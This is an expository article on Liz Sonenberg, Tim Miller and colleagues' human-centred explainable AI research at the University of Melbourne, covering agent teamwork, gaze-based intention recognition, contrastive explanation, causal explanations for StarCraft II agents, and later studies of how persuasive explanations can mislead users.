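# Liz Sonenberg, Tim Miller and human-centred explainable AI at the University of Melbourne

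## The people and their early work on human-agent teams

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems work in ways too complex for anyone to follow directly, but the people who use them or are affected by their decisions need to judge whether those decisions are correct and fair. The field has no agreed definition of an explainable decision. In 2019, Tim Miller, a computer scientist now at the University of Queensland, proposed a practical one, under which a decision is explainable if someone can understand why the system made it and how they could change the inputs to get a different answer.

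Researchers in human-centred explainable AI start from how people ask for, understand and use explanations, and they test their methods on people. Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg did this work for years at the University of Melbourne with colleagues and doctoral students. The university's project page, *Explainable artificial intelligence*, lists what they set out to study: which questions people want answered, what makes an explanation good for a person, how to extract explanations and causes from opaque decision-making models, and how to communicate them. Miller and Sonenberg had been publishing together since at least 2014. They then studied teamwork, particularly what team members, human or software, need to know about one another.

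### Researchers, students and funding

Sonenberg, who holds a PhD from Monash University, is professor emerita in Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems. Outside Opinion, where she is a senior associate, says in its profile *Professor Liz Sonenberg* that she was head of the Department of Information Systems, dean of the Faculty of Science and pro vice-chancellor before retiring from full-time work in 2026. Her research has continued, and the University of Melbourne's *Prof Liz Sonenberg* lists a grant dated 2026 for "An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence".

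Miller earned his PhD at the University of Queensland, then became a professor of computer science at Melbourne and co-founded its Centre for AI and Digital Ethics. He has since returned to Queensland as a professor of artificial intelligence, and remains an honorary professor at Melbourne. On his own page, *Tim Miller*, he describes his mission as improving what expert decision-makers can do "by using artificial intelligence to do the hard things". He has continued to work with Sonenberg since the move. The University of Queensland's *Professor Tim Miller* lists two 2025 journal articles they wrote together, one of them on explanations for tactical decisions.

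Sonenberg and Miller worked repeatedly with four colleagues. Frank Vetere directed Melbourne's Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces, whose researchers studied gaze, touch, voice and gesture as ways of interacting with computers. Eduardo Velloso worked on eye tracking in games and had moved to the University of Sydney by 2024. Piers Howe came from Melbourne's school of psychology. Mor Vered, now at Monash, had earlier devised methods for recognising people's goals while they are still acting.

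Miller lists his research students and their supervisors in *Students*. Ronal Singh wrote his thesis, *Designing for Multi-Agent Collaboration: A Shared Mental Model Perspective*, under Miller and Sonenberg. Prashan Madumal worked with Miller, Sonenberg and Vetere on explaining reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and received a PhD in July 2022. Thao Le worked on explainable machine learning under Miller, Sonenberg and their former student Singh. Henrietta Lyons and Abeer Alshehri also belonged to the XAI project, but Miller lists other co-supervisors for them. Lyons studied how people contest automated decisions, with Velloso as co-supervisor, and Alshehri studied explainable intention recognition, with Vered.

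Singh went on to Data61, the data-science arm of Australia's national research agency CSIRO. Madumal, who had won a Google PhD Fellowship, took a postdoctoral post at the Oxford Internet Institute.

The Australian Research Council, a government funder, paid for much of the explanation work through grant DP190103414, "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: A Human-Centred Approach". The grant was A$380,000, and the project ran from January 2019 to December 2022, a year longer than first planned. According to the Council's public record of the award, *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2018), trial deployments had created a demand for explanations that the designers of AI systems had not adequately considered. The project was to produce "validated methods" for explaining AI decisions to people, drawing on human-computer interaction, computer science and cognitive psychology. The Council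 also expected people to understand AI decisions better and trust them more, which would ease some public concerns.

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and Microsoft Research also supported the XAI project. Microsoft funded the group through Vetere's centre as well, for a more specific project. An automated planner works only from the model its designers built, so it can fail in a situation they didn't foresee. The researchers wanted people with no training in AI to be able to supply the missing knowledge with a glance or a touch while the planner was running.

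### What software teammates should tell each other

A mental model is the simplified picture a person uses to explain and predict what happens around them. When people work as a team, their models come to overlap, and psychologists call this overlap a shared mental model. More than a decade of research on human teams has linked greater overlap to better performance, usually on the grounds that members can anticipate what the others need and will do next. In *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016) took their definition from psychologists of expert decision-making, for whom shared knowledge lets members "form accurate explanations and expectations for the task". Explanation here meant a member's own understanding of events, and the sense of an account that one party gives to another came later.

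Singh's thesis used shared mental models as a perspective on designing for collaboration, and the 2016 paper narrowed the subject to whether team members should tell each other what they intend to do or what they know about the world. One earlier simulation study had found that teams gained more from sharing intentions, while another had found that they gained more from sharing beliefs about the world. Both had looked at tasks done largely in sequence, so Singh and colleagues varied how closely the members' jobs depended on each other.

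They used Blocks World for Teams, a simulated search-and-delivery task. Each run had nine rooms and 35 coloured blocks, and the team had to bring six of the blocks to a drop zone. All the team members were software agents. They had a map but could not see one another, and they had to enter a room to find out what was in it. Three of the messages they could send conveyed intentions: that an agent was heading for a certain room, meant to collect a certain block, or had delivered a block and was free for a new goal. Another three conveyed world knowledge: that a needed block was in a certain room, that an agent had picked it up, or that an agent had already searched a room.

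In the sequential version of the task, one side delivered the first three blocks and the other side the last three. In the reciprocal version, the two sides had to alternate. In the "team" version, the order did not matter, but some blocks were so heavy that two agents had to lift them together. Singh and colleagues tested teams of two agents and teams of four, which were made up of two pairs. They ran each of 48 combinations of task, team and communication 30 times, for a total of 1,440 runs, and judged a team by how fast it finished.

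Sharing intentions helped most when the agents depended most on one another. In the heavy-lifting task, teams that shared intentions mostly finished sooner than teams that shared world knowledge, because an agent that knew another's plans could avoid duplicating them. When two agents worked in sequence, sharing world knowledge was faster. Each agent had its own three blocks to find and neither could get in the other's way, so a message about where a block lay saved a search. In four-agent teams, two agents might go after the same block, and sharing intentions became as useful as sharing world knowledge even in the sequential task. When the researchers added heavy blocks to the sequential and reciprocal tasks, teams did best by sharing intentions within each pair and world knowledge with everybody. Team size therefore explains part of the disagreement between the earlier studies, though Singh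 and colleagues thought that differences in how agents used the information might also explain some of it.

They also measured the overlap. Each time a block reached the drop zone, they recorded every agent's beliefs and goals, ran the same set of queries on each record and scored how closely the results agreed. Teams with higher agreement generally finished faster, as is also true of human teams.

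The number of messages, however, did not correlate with performance, and in some of the larger teams extra communication made things worse. The agents were programmed to look two blocks ahead, so news of a block's location could send several of them after it at once. Singh and colleagues accepted that a better look-ahead rule could fix this. The problem was a mismatch between the information agents received and the reasoning they applied to it. Much else in the experiment also depended on simple rules, such as resolving clashes on a first-come, first-served basis and helping only when asked. The researchers hoped the findings would help in designing agents that communicate well with people, but the experiment did not test this. A person who hears that a colleague is carrying a heavy block may well go to help without being asked.

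### Inferring intentions from eye movements

People seldom state their intentions outright, so an agent that works with them has to infer what they mean to do. In *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2018) tried to do this using both the moves a person had made and where the person had looked. Sonenberg, Vetere, Velloso and Joshua Newn, then a doctoral student at Vetere's centre, were co-authors. The setting was a digital version of the competitive board game Ticket to Ride, in which players claim railway routes between neighbouring cities on a map of North America. Each player holds secret tickets naming pairs of cities to connect, and loses points for failing to connect them. Players have reason to hide their plans, because an opponent who guesses them can claim a route they need first.

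The method uses AI planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Suppose a player starts at Santa Fe and claims the route to Denver. Oklahoma City now looks unlikely as a destination, because a sensible player would have gone there directly. Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg all remain plausible, and the moves alone don't favour any of them. If the player has also been looking at the route between Helena and Seattle, Seattle becomes the best guess.

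The program turns this reasoning into probabilities as follows.

1. It divides the screen into target areas, such as routes and cards, and records how often and for how long the player looks at each. A look counts once it lasts 60 milliseconds.
2. It gives each possible intention a gaze score, the logarithm of a weighted sum in which total looking time counts for 0.8 and the number of looks (multiplied by 60 milliseconds, to put both on the same scale) for 0.2. The logarithm stops an old favourite from swamping a new interest. The researchers preferred this to discounting old looks, since a player may stop looking at a route precisely because the plan is settled.
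3. It divides each score by the sum of all the scores. The results serve as prior probabilities, the odds before the program considers any moves.
4. For each pair of cities the player might be trying to connect, it plans a path that includes the routes already claimed and compares it with the best path overall. The more routes the two have in common, the better that intention fits the moves.
5. It combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

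P(intention | moves, gaze) ∝ P(moves | intention) × P(intention | gaze)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that, once the intention is known, the gaze does not affect the probability of the moves. The researchers justified this assumption by dropping the gaze data for a route once the player had claimed it. They also simplified the game by having their planner treat every player as holding wild cards, which can stand in for any colour, and ignore aims such as blocking an opponent or building the longest line.

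Twenty pairs of players took part, and in each pair one player saw a live heatmap of where the other was looking. The watched player knew that the eye tracker was recording but not that the opponent could see the data. The researchers analysed only the watched players, over 20 games and about seven hours of play. When they considered the program's ten highest-ranked routes out of a possible 79, accuracy was 71% with gaze and 47% without. For the single top-ranked route, it was 55% with gaze and 23% without. Even with gaze, the ten-route version found only half of the routes that players claimed. In The Conversation, members of the team presented the 55% and 23% as rates of predicting the next move, but the paper's stated aim was to predict a player's next several moves.

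With gaze data, the program also made its correct inferences earlier, on average 327 seconds before the move rather than 233, and took no longer to compute them. Accuracy improved in 16 of the 20 games, stayed the same in three and fell in one. In that game the players were trying to block each other and kept changing their plans, so the record of where they had looked contained more noise than useful information.

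Singh, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition*, reported a larger study of the approach with 40 participants. Intentions are easier to recognise when players don't suspect they are being watched. People who know that an opponent can see their gaze will look at decoy routes, which fool human observers. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, therefore dropped the assumption that people are rational and honest. They tested new models on 30 people playing a navigation game and on data from 40 Ticket to Ride players. One model that used both gaze and actions gave promising results in both studies compared with the previous best method.

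### From teammates to explanations

In the gaze experiments the machine learns about the person, while explanation helps the person understand what the machine is doing and why. The Melbourne researchers treated both as parts of working together. In *Multimodal human-agent collaboration*, a University of Melbourne description of the project with Vetere's centre, they wrote of "creating common knowledge between the human and the agent", so that the agent's help would match what its user expected and deserve more trust. On the XAI project they likewise treated explanation as an interaction between person and machine. Singh, Miller, Sonenberg, Vetere and Velloso worked on both projects, and Alshehri combined the two subjects in a thesis on how a system that infers people's intentions should explain its inferences.

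The research on teamwork and the research on explanation overlapped. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg published their 2017 paper on "inmates running the asylum", which argued for building XAI on the social and behavioural sciences, a year before the first of these gaze results appeared, and work on intention recognition continued long afterwards. The two lines of research shared people and an interest in what each party needs to know about the other. Singh's work is the clearest example. It began with messages between block-carrying agents, and by 2024, in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues were studying whether someone refused a loan can tell from an explanation what to do about it.

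## The argument that explanations should be designed for their users

In a 2004 book, Alan Cooper argued that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for people like themselves. He called this "the inmates running the asylum". Miller, Howe and Sonenberg used the phrase in the subtitle of *Explainable AI*, a 2017 paper for a workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The title was tongue-in-cheek, but they meant the comparison seriously and warned that most XAI researchers, themselves included, were building explanations for one another.

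They argued that the experts who understand a decision-making model best are poor judges of what other people will find explanatory, so leaving them to choose the explanations will often fail. They concluded that XAI researchers should build their methods on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know about how people explain things to each other, and test the results on people.

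The claim about experts rested mainly on the analogy with software. Miller and colleagues reported no experiment in which an expert's explanation failed with lay users. Some support came later in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which cites a study where specialists greatly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped to create.

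Others were making similar calls. A few months earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They set out three ways to evaluate an explanation: with real users doing the real task, with lay people doing a simplified task, or without people, using a proxy such as how few features a model relies on. They thought a proxy was most appropriate once experiments on people had shown that it tracked something useful. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had also asked in 2016 for XAI techniques that developers could evaluate intensively with people. Miller and colleagues quoted both with approval, and added much more about what the social sciences had found.

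### What people expect of an explanation

Most of that material comes from a longer work that Miller wrote alone, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which surveys more than 250 publications on explanation and draws out their implications for AI. He had circulated a draft in June 2017, and the joint paper summarises parts of it and refers readers to it for the rest. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the work in February 2019. The two works are easy to treat as one, and Miller sometimes did so himself. He gave a talk under the survey's title, with an abstract taken largely from the joint paper, at *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), an OZCHI workshop that Madumal, Singh, Newn and Vetere organised.

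The joint paper illustrates its main finding with the question of why Mr Jones opened a window. It treats why-questions as having the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the asker expected. An answer that addresses the foil is a contrastive explanation. If the asker expected Mr Jones to turn on the air conditioner, "because he was hot" doesn't explain his choice, since being hot is a reason to do either, but "because the air conditioner is broken" does. "Because he was hot" also fails if the asker wants to know why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer to the window, didn't open it. "Because Ms Smith was cold" would answer that question.

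In the survey, Miller adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for finding such answers, which is to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Miller applies it to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If asked why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, the program can cite the eight legs, because beetles have six. This shorter answer is still true without mentioning eyes, wings or stings. If asked why it chose fly over beetle, the program should cite the eyes (five against two, in Miller's simplified scheme) and not the legs, because both have six.

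People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller suggests asking for it, inferring it from gaze or gesture, or assuming that the person expected the normal case. For example, a patient who asks about a diagnosis of glaucoma could see a comparison with typical people who don't have the disease. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, don't accept that there is always a foil. They think that people who ask out of curiosity may want the unbroken chain of causes that led to an event, and that contrastive questions arise mostly when something unexpected has happened. Miller's survey is about everyday explanations of particular events and decisions, where surprise is a common reason for asking. An auditor who wants to know how a system behaves in general is asking for a different kind of explanation.

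People also select which causes to mention. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for a story about a fatal car crash, and although the story was only a few paragraphs long, the chain contained more than 20 events and 30 causes. People pick one or two causes rather than listing them all, and they favour those that are recent, abnormal or intended. They say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. They will pass over a recent cause for an earlier one if somebody intended it. If a man dies from poison in his food, people explain his death by the poison, but if they learn that someone put it there to kill him, they explain it by that person's act.

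For this reason Miller distinguishes finding causes from explaining. A program that extracts a causal chain and displays it has only found causes. In his view this is often the easier part, because the causes are already in the model.

What an explanation should include depends on the listener, which is why Miller and colleagues describe explanation as a conversation. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims: say what you believe, say as much as is necessary, keep to what is relevant, and put it well. The maxims apply equally to diagrams and sentences, and they imply that a good explainer keeps track of what the listener already knows. In the survey, Miller warns that a system that explains every decision unasked will become more distracting as its users learn how it works.

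The most awkward finding for designers is the one Miller sums up as "Probabilities probably don't matter", though he adds that truth and likelihood are important. Statistics alone seldom satisfy people. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class did too. People don't always prefer the likeliest explanation, because they also value explanations that are simple, cover many events and fit what they already believe.

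The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested how strongly people prefer simple explanations. She described patients whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Without figures for how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. When the figures made the combination more likely, this preference weakened, but people still chose the combination only when it was much more probable. The bias shrank further when Lombrozo told them the combination's probability directly. Part of the preference therefore looks like a mistake that better information can correct, and a system designed to satisfy the preference would exploit that mistake.

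### How often researchers test explanations on people

To see whether XAI researchers were using any of this, Miller and colleagues scanned the 23 papers on the workshop's reading list. Other researchers had suggested the papers, so the list was not chosen to suit the argument. They excluded Lombrozo's review of the psychology of explanation and scored the other 22 papers, 17 of which they judged to be about explainable AI. A paper got 1 for social science if it cited experimental work on how people explain, and 2 if it also based its method on that work. It got a separate point for validation if its evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour.

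Four of the 17 on-topic papers cited relevant social science, and one built on it. (In the text that one is among the four, but in the table it is a fifth.) The table also shows validation on people for four of the 14 on-topic papers that had something to test. The other three were reviews or position papers. Four out of 14 is low, but the text's claim that serious behavioural experiments "are not currently being undertaken" suggests even fewer.

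In the paper-by-paper scores, none of the four papers that tested explanations on people was among the five that cited any of the social science Miller and colleagues were looking for. They don't discuss this, but neither practice seems to have led to the other.

Miller and colleagues singled out Marco Ribeiro and colleagues for "remarkable work" on explaining classifiers, even though Ribeiro's team had scored 0 for social science. The team had learned what people wanted by running its own experiments. Miller and colleagues argued that not everybody can do that, and that those who can't should start from the existing research. They also accepted proxy studies, especially for methods in early development, and did not call for a behavioural experiment in every XAI paper. Their claim is therefore more modest than the paper's title suggests. It is that psychology is a sound starting point and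 that somebody eventually has to test the explanations on people.

Eight years later, Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reused the validation score on a far larger scale. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 XAI papers, of which 253 had words in their title or abstract that suggested evaluation by people. The team read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported some kind of human study.

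The true share is almost certainly higher. The filter looked for words such as "human" or "user" close before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It would have excluded an abstract that used only the phrase "user study" or mentioned only "participants". Suh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. Other counts are higher. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It identified user studies in 11% of them and new methods in 77%, and agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 answers they spot-checked. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that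 one in five were evaluated with users. None of these counts is comparable with the four out of 14 from a reading list, so they can't show whether the field has improved.

Suh and colleagues also misreport the earlier scan. They write that none of the 23 papers included any empirical testing, but the table lists five that did, four of them on-topic. Their complaint about the social-science score, which they did not reuse, is fairer. They say it is hard to tell which computer science papers count as contributing to the understanding of explanation.

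Only 11 of the 253 papers cited the "inmates" paper, and six of those tested their explanations on people, about the same proportion as in the rest. The numbers are small, but they fit Moshkovitz and colleagues' view of the whole field. They argue that researchers have known about these calls for years, and that the main problem is that they seldom state what an explanation is for, so they have no clear way to tell whether it works. Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners also supports this view, with 44% reporting that they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

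### When convincing explanations mislead

If people prefer simple explanations to likely ones, an explainer that learns from people may tell them what they want to hear. Miller's survey gives some support to this worry. He writes that when the aim is to win a user's trust, persuasion could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads the person to act in some positive way. The joint paper makes the more guarded claim that simpler explanations which people understand and accept may be more useful for establishing trust, "if this is the primary goal of the explanation".

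Herman stated the objection in the same year, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). She distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. She criticised testing explanations on people, which Miller and colleagues wanted more of. She argued that people trust explanations that match their expectations, so when those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score better by agreeing with them, and researchers will then copy whatever scored well. She proposed first producing the most faithful explanation and then simplifying it, so that anyone could see how much accuracy the simplification had lost.

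Later experiments support her argument. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

Participants who were shown the explanations picked the correct prediction out of four only 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They still preferred a model with explanations to one without.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that nobody should trust. It predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, it is right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts everyone will pass. The researchers showed 83 people the model's decisions and asked them to judge eight candidates each. One group saw little else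 beyond the candidate's profile and where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics as well as charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of the additions revealed that the model used only race and gender.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also over-relied on it more, agreeing with it 89.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 75.3%, and were more satisfied with the explanation. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing.

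This result counts against using satisfaction to test explanations. Suh and colleagues found that many of the human studies they read only asked people whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. The result counts less against the advice on what an explanation should contain, because the charts that misled people were long and irrelevant, and Grice's maxims would have ruled most of them out.

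A contrastive answer can be short and entirely true, as with the spider's legs, and nothing in the case for contrastive explanation requires choosing a simple cause over a likelier one. But even a truthful explanation can give people a less accurate picture of a system if it leaves things out. Miller's survey describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues on explanations for song recommendations, in which people formed the most accurate picture of the system from explanations that were both correct and complete, although they felt these weren't worth the effort.

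Researchers who accept the "inmates" diagnosis have raised the same concern. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, agree that researchers' interests drive XAI more than users' needs do. (Two of them, David Martens and Foster Provost, had written one of the papers that scored 0 on both counts in 2017.) But they warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's own view of the case, even though the model's reasoning does not. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), on the other hand, cites Miller's survey in support of explanations that put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail, though it also quotes an expert who fears that a false explanation in medicine could be fatal.

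Faithfulness alone isn't enough either, because people must be able to follow the explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a double bind between faithful explanations that people can't use and usable ones that are only loosely tied to what the model did. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers have to test for both qualities. They cite the 2017 paper in calling human evaluation the gold standard for whether explanations help people. But a person who sees a strange explanation can't tell whether the fault lies with the model or with the explanation method, so Dembinsky and colleagues also want separate, automatic checks of faithfulness. They reviewed 362 publications that offer or use such checks.

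One kind of experiment on people partly tests both at once. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim described showing someone an explanation and a new input, then asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the idea to language models that explain their own answers. An observer predicts the model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. An explanation's persuasiveness does little to improve these predictions. Someone who had taken Correll's charts at face value, for example, would expect a Black man with excellent grades to pass, and would be wrong about the model. The Melbourne researchers used a similar prediction test to evaluate action influence models, their causal method for explaining what a software agent does.

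## Explanation as cause and as conversation

In his survey, Miller treats explanation as both a cognitive process, finding and selecting causes, and a social one, conveying them to the explainee. Madumal worked on both as a doctoral student and presented the project at a 2019 conference as "Explainable agency in intelligent agents". For the cognitive process, the group modelled the effects of a software agent's actions, and for the social process, they derived rules of conversation from transcripts of real conversations.

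### Action influence models

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns a policy, a rule for choosing the action likely to bring the most reward over time. Many of these agents are "model-free", meaning that they learn which actions bring reward without learning how the world works. The policy alone isn't enough to answer "why not?", because the answer depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) addressed this by adding an action influence model, which their program learns while the agent trains.

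They started from structural causal models, which they took from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. These models represent causes with variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Drawn as a graph, a model has an arrow to each variable from the ones that affect it. An action influence model also labels every arrow with an action, and gives each variable a separate equation for each action that can change it.

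The main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, put up buildings, train soldiers and attack. The researchers cut it down to four actions and nine variables. One of the equations is:

number of own units = F(supply depots, barracks), when the agent trains marines

The same two variables do not affect the number of units when the agent does something else. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent the rewards, which here are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

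The researchers drew the graph by hand, deciding in advance which variables affect which others and through which action. The program then learned the equations. At every step of training, it stored the state of the game, the action, the reward and the next state. It drew random batches from these records and, for each record, adjusted only the equations for the action taken. For instance, a record of the agent building a supply depot changed only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. Any regression method can fit the equations, and linear regression was usually good enough.

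To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. The whole chain could overwhelm the person asking, so the program keeps only the two ends. It gives the variable that the action changes directly as the immediate reason. It gives the rewards and the variables just before them as the goal, because psychologists had found that people rely heavily on goals when they explain actions.

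For a "why not" question, the program compares two chains and reports where they differ. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The program uses the equations to work out when barracks would have been the better choice, and gets the same figures except for three supply depots instead of one. A template turns this difference into an answer saying roughly that building a depot was more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

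This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, but a thin one. It omits both numbers and the game rule that makes depots matter. A player needs at least one depot before building barracks, and more depots to support more marines.

### Testing the explanations on people

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. All of them watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group saw only the clips. The other three could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, and received a written answer with a diagram. One of these three groups received answers from an earlier method that names relevant variables, as in "action A is likely to increase variable P". Another received answers from the action influence model, and the last received answers from a more detailed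 version of the model that broke actions down into smaller steps.

All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four clips, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain that participants had already seen. In the other four, the behaviour was new, but they could work it out by combining chains. A correct prediction scored two points, "I don't know" scored one and a wrong prediction scored nothing, for a maximum of 16.

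| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed version did not do significantly better than either of those two. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored eight, so the researchers also rescored the test with no points for that answer, and the means hardly changed. With that scoring, the causal group got about five and a half of the eight predictions right, and the group with no explanation got a little over four.

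People rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. Trust did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. Madumal and colleagues thought that trust might take more interaction to develop, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If so, a good explanation would not have raised trust in it.

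Unlike the relevant-variable explanations, the causal ones named the agent's goal, linked the action to it and compared the action with an alternative. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, so the advantage may come as much from mentioning goals as from causal structure.

The choice of game also favoured the method. Before the human study, the researchers tested how well the equations alone predicted an agent's next action in six environments. Accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II, while the best results in the other five ranged from 57% to 86%. The lowest was for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, which the model couldn't handle properly. Participants in the human study saw explanations only from StarCraft II, where the model was most accurate, all taken from a recording of a single 22-minute game.

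### Adding what an action makes possible

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers identified a deeper problem with their first model, which is that its equations describe the game and not the agent's policy. An explanation drawn from them gives a reason an action would be good, which may not be the reason the agent chose it.

They also studied how people themselves explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty people watched agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations. They often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, saying for example that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The researchers called the later action "distal" and added it to the explanations they generated.

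In the new method, a decision tree learns to imitate the agent's choices using a series of yes-or-no tests on the state of the game. The hand-drawn causal graph filters out variables in the tree that have no causal connection with the action. A neural network predicts which later action the current one enables. If someone asks why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks, the answer is now that the agent has fewer units than the ideal 18, and that training marines enables it to attack, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

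The tree predicted agents' actions better than the old equations did in all six environments, though in one the margin was less than a percentage point. It still only imitates the policy, but its errors are at least about the agent rather than the game.

In the new study, 90 people each saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II software and received a different kind of explanation in each. The scenarios were the ordinary game, a rescue mission, and a task in which the participant had to help the agent build a series of structures. The figures are the percentages of correct answers.

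| Scenario | Distal | Causal | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 60 | 50–53 | 38 |
| Rescue | 80 | 71 | 62 |
| Collaboration | 81 | 50 | 46 |

(The paper gives two figures for causal explanations in the ordinary game.) Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal ones only in the collaboration. Causal explanations, the original method, were significantly better than no explanation only in the ordinary game, and a second statistical test there put the difference just short of significance (p = 0.056).

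The researchers left open why distal explanations helped so much in the collaboration. The question there was different in that participants had to say what they would do next, not what the agent would do. People who have to fit in with an agent probably gain more from hearing what it is working towards than people who only watch it. Singh's simulated teams likewise gained most from sharing intentions when their members depended most on each other.

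Miller also led defence-funded experiments outside games, described in the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, in which people allocated resources with the help of an AI planner. Those who received explanations performed better and trusted the planner more than those who received none. The higher trust contrasts with the StarCraft II result, suggesting that the effect of explanations on trust depends on the system and the task.

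In 2025 Michelle Blom, Singh, Miller, Sonenberg and three others published the journal article "Improving tactical decision-making through multiobjective contrastive explanations". A "why not" question is harder to answer when there are several objectives, because the rejected option may be better on one and worse on another. A good answer has to explain this trade-off as well as how the options differ.

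### Learning the graph from data

Both of Madumal's methods need someone to draw the causal graph first. If that person leaves out an arrow, the explanations can't include that cause, and if they add one that doesn't belong, the program may fit an equation to a coincidence and present it as a cause. Madumal and colleagues argued that specifying the direction of causes is much easier than modelling a whole environment, and that researchers can check the graph against data. They accepted that drawing graphs by hand might not be feasible in larger environments, and planned to have the program discover the graphs during training.

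Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, did this at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. For each pair of variables, their program tests whether the later value of one still depends on the current value of the other once all the other current values are known. If it does, the program draws an arrow between them. Neural networks then estimate how much each cause matters under a given action, which turns the general graph into an action influence model. The method also handles continuous actions. In an artificial environment with known causes, it recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for a version without the discovery step.

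They also tried it on a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent must produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. The program found that barracks require a supply depot, that marines come from barracks and that depots limit the number of marines. It did not find that more workers bring in more money, which any human player knows. The agent had seldom tried building more workers, so the data contained too little evidence of the link.

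Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The explanation would mislead someone who wanted to learn the game. But Yu and colleagues trained the agent with the same causal model they used to explain it, so the gap in the graph was also in what the agent had to learn from. A graph drawn by an expert would have included a reason the agent probably didn't have. Their experiments measured the model's accuracy and how well agents learned with it, not whether the explanations helped people.

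The method still depends on human judgement to select variables. The game's interface supplies hundreds, too many for the discovery step, so Yu and colleagues chose six.

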